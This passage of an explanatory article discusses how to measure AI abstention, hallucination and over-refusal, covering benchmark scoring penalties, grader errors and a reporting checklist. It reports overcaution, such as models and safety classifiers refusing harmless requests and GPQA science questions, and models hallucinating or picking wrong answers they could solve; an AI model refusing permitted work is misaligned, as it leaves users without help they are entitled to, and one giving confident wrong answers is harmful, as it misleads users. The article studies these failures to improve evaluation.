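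The hallucination rate can also lower a model's score on a larger index when the model improves. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 of those 15 points. If it turned all its abstentions and partial answers into right answers, it would have 78% right and 22% wrong. Every question it failed would then count as a hallucination, so its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and it would get only 7.8 points, even though its net score would rise.

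The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which uses three-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and programming to test for problems that short questions can miss. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated in about 30% of cases. On the research questions, search cut references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of the claims still lacked support in the source cited. Opus 4.5 is about a year old, so these rates are probably out of date. Separating nonexistent sources from unsupported claims is still useful for grading long answers, where a model may need to withhold one claim and keep the rest.

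### Harmless prompts and safety refusals

XSTest, like OR-Bench, consists of harmless prompts that look risky, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Wen and colleagues describe a way to grade XSTest in which GPT-4 sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The partial category is needed because a model can answer part of a request and decline the rest. A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on harmless prompts, so developers should report that score alongside results on harmful prompts.

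AI laboratories mostly report these results in words rather than numbers. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 is among the recent models that least often refuse benign requests. It also says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses more legitimate requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests. Claude Fable 5.1's safety classifiers, which are separate from the model, still block some harmless uses, according to Anthropic. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. These comparisons use Anthropic's own tests, so they are better for tracking one company's models than for comparing companies.

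Such refusals can distort a test of knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a run of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which Claude Opus 4.8 retried whatever Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93.18%. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Recording those refusals as "I don't know" would make the model look unsure of the science. Safety refusals therefore need a separate category, even in benchmarks that don't test safety.

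### Penalties that change little

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested whether penalizing wrong answers, to discourage guessing, changes how models rank. It applied scoring rules from school examinations to 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Under negative marking, a model scored zero points for abstaining and lost $1/(n-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $n$ options. The resulting ranking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy.

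The size of the penalty explains much of this. With four options, the penalty is 1/3 and the answering threshold is 25%, which is also the chance of guessing correctly at random. Guessing therefore never has a lower expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 or 3 is still worth trying, because it would separate models that abstain when unsure from models that guess far more clearly.

Confidence-based marking uses a finer scale, on which the model picks low, medium or high confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Medium gives the best expected score once the chance of being right reaches 67%, and high does once it reaches 80%. Ranking models this way also gave an order close to the ranking by accuracy. Rankings differed more under rules that had the model eliminate wrong options or keep trying until it was right, but those rules test other skills.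 The study did find differences in behaviour that accuracy doesn't show. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open model, often did.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) stated the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. They removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told models that a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0. They also told models to abstain if no listed option was valid.

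| Model | Right with the answer listed | Abstained with it removed | Chose a wrong option on questions it reliably solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column covers questions GPT-5 had answered correctly in all three earlier runs. It could solve these problems, yet in one case in ten it chose an option that didn't match its solution.

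Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. At penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions it reliably solved. Wording mattered much more. When Kim and Jung stated only the penalties, without the warning that every option might be invalid, the share of wrong choices rose from 12.8% to 23.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 9.1% to 31.2% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

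This agrees with Moon's finding that a line about reply format affects answers more than the stated threshold does, but it is weaker evidence that models ignore penalties. With 4 points for a right answer, the three penalties correspond to thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model would abstain at all three if it had detected the trick in the question, and would choose a wrong option at all three if it had fairly high confidence in that option. Testing sensitivity to a penalty requires questions on which the model's confidence lies between the thresholds.

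### Options that give the abstention away

Listing "none of these" as an option shows a model that it can abstain, and a model choosing at random will sometimes pick it. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured the effect with a technique that needs no such option. They pool the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. They also delete some of the right answers, which makes those questions unanswerable. The model may reply "none" but isn't told how often to do so, and a program can grade the result without a judge.

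The right answer was removed from two of every five questions on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, which made those questions unanswerable. The models received the same questions in both formats. "Answered anyway" is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered, and "declined needlessly" is the share of answerable questions that it declined.

| Model | Pooled: answered anyway / declined needlessly | Printed "none" option: answered anyway / declined needlessly |
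|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% / 20.3% | 10.3% / 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% / 4.6% | 24.2% / 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% / 0.0% | 52.2% / 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% / 2.6% | 44.0% / 13.1% |

Qwen3-32B looks unable to abstain in the first format and moderately able in the second. The printed option made all 11 models answer fewer unanswerable questions and ten of them decline more answerable ones. Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off or as low as possible, so the levels may be lower than these models can reach, but the comparison between formats is fair. ArcticAbstain also prints its abstention option, so its rates may not predict how often the same models say "I don't know" unprompted.

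Reports of multiple-choice results should state how the model could abstain. If the model will answer free-text questions, a free-text test is better, though grading it takes more work.

### Abstentions that the grader misses

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines the other 45. If a grader mislabels ten of the abstentions as wrong answers, the share of wrong answers rises from 15% to 25%, and precision on attempted questions falls from 73% to 62%. This error is largest for the models that abstain most, so it can hide the benefit of abstention training.

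Xu and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat 7B to detect abstentions and extract answers, the same weak model they started training from. Phrase matching is more predictable, but it misses any wording that isn't on its list. Hedged answers are hard to classify with either method. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring partial abstentions as a weighted sum. It is simpler to count every reply that contains a gradable answer as an attempt, as long as the developer discloses this rule.

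Leaving out replies that can't be parsed can make results misleading. Kim and Jung report that Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of cases when the right option was missing, slightly more often than GPT-5. But only 76.9% of its responses were usable, so its true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on how many of the rest were abstentions.

### Labels that differ between models

Which questions count as "known" depends on the model, so over-refusal rates for two models usually cover different questions. Kim and Jung give this warning about the last column of their table. GPT-4.1-nano solved fewer problems, and the ones it solves reliably probably don't include the hardest. Its 45.5% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 10.2%, though the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A fair comparison would use the questions that all the models answer reliably.

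The same problem arises when comparing one model before and after training. Suppose a model knew the answers to 50 questions before training. Afterward, it has forgotten ten of them and declines those questions, and it also declines eight of the 40 it still knows. With labels made before training, over-refusal is 18 out of 50, or 36%. With labels made after training, it is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The first figure includes every answer users have lost, while the second includes only those a better abstention policy could recover, so a developer who reports only the second leaves out the forgotten answers.

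### What to report before and after training

A reader could judge most abstention training from the items below. Each item needs figures for both the starting model and the trained model, measured with the same questions, prompts and grader.

1. **Right, wrong and abstained shares**, with the number of questions and a confidence interval. Give them separately for the training domain and for at least one other. Readers can calculate most other scores from these.
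2. **Penalised accuracy at penalties of 1, 3 and 9**, and the penalty at which the trained model overtakes the starting one. Mark any score below zero.
3. **The result of random abstention at the same coverage.** On TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues' trained model answered 68% of the questions, with 50.1% right and 18.1% wrong. If the starting model had declined questions at random until it reached that coverage, it would have had about 41% right and 27% wrong. The difference is a better sign of self-knowledge than the fall in errors.
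4. **Over-refusal on questions the starting model knew**, with the number of samples and the cut-off behind the label. Add the share of declined questions that the trained model gets right when told to answer.
5. **Abstention on matched answerable and unanswerable questions**, as two rates and the difference between them.
6. **Brier score and AUROC on all questions**, with a forced answer and a confidence for those the model would decline. This keeps the set of questions the same before and after.
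7. **Refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones**, with safety refusals counted separately from "I don't know" throughout.
8. **The abstained share without the instruction to abstain**, and with one reworded version of it.
9. **The grader's agreement with a person** on about 100 replies, half of them abstentions, and the share of replies that it couldn't parse.

Researchers should repeat the training with at least three random seeds if the budget allows, and report the range of scores. If the budget allows only one run, they should say so, because a difference of a few points between two methods may then be due to chance.
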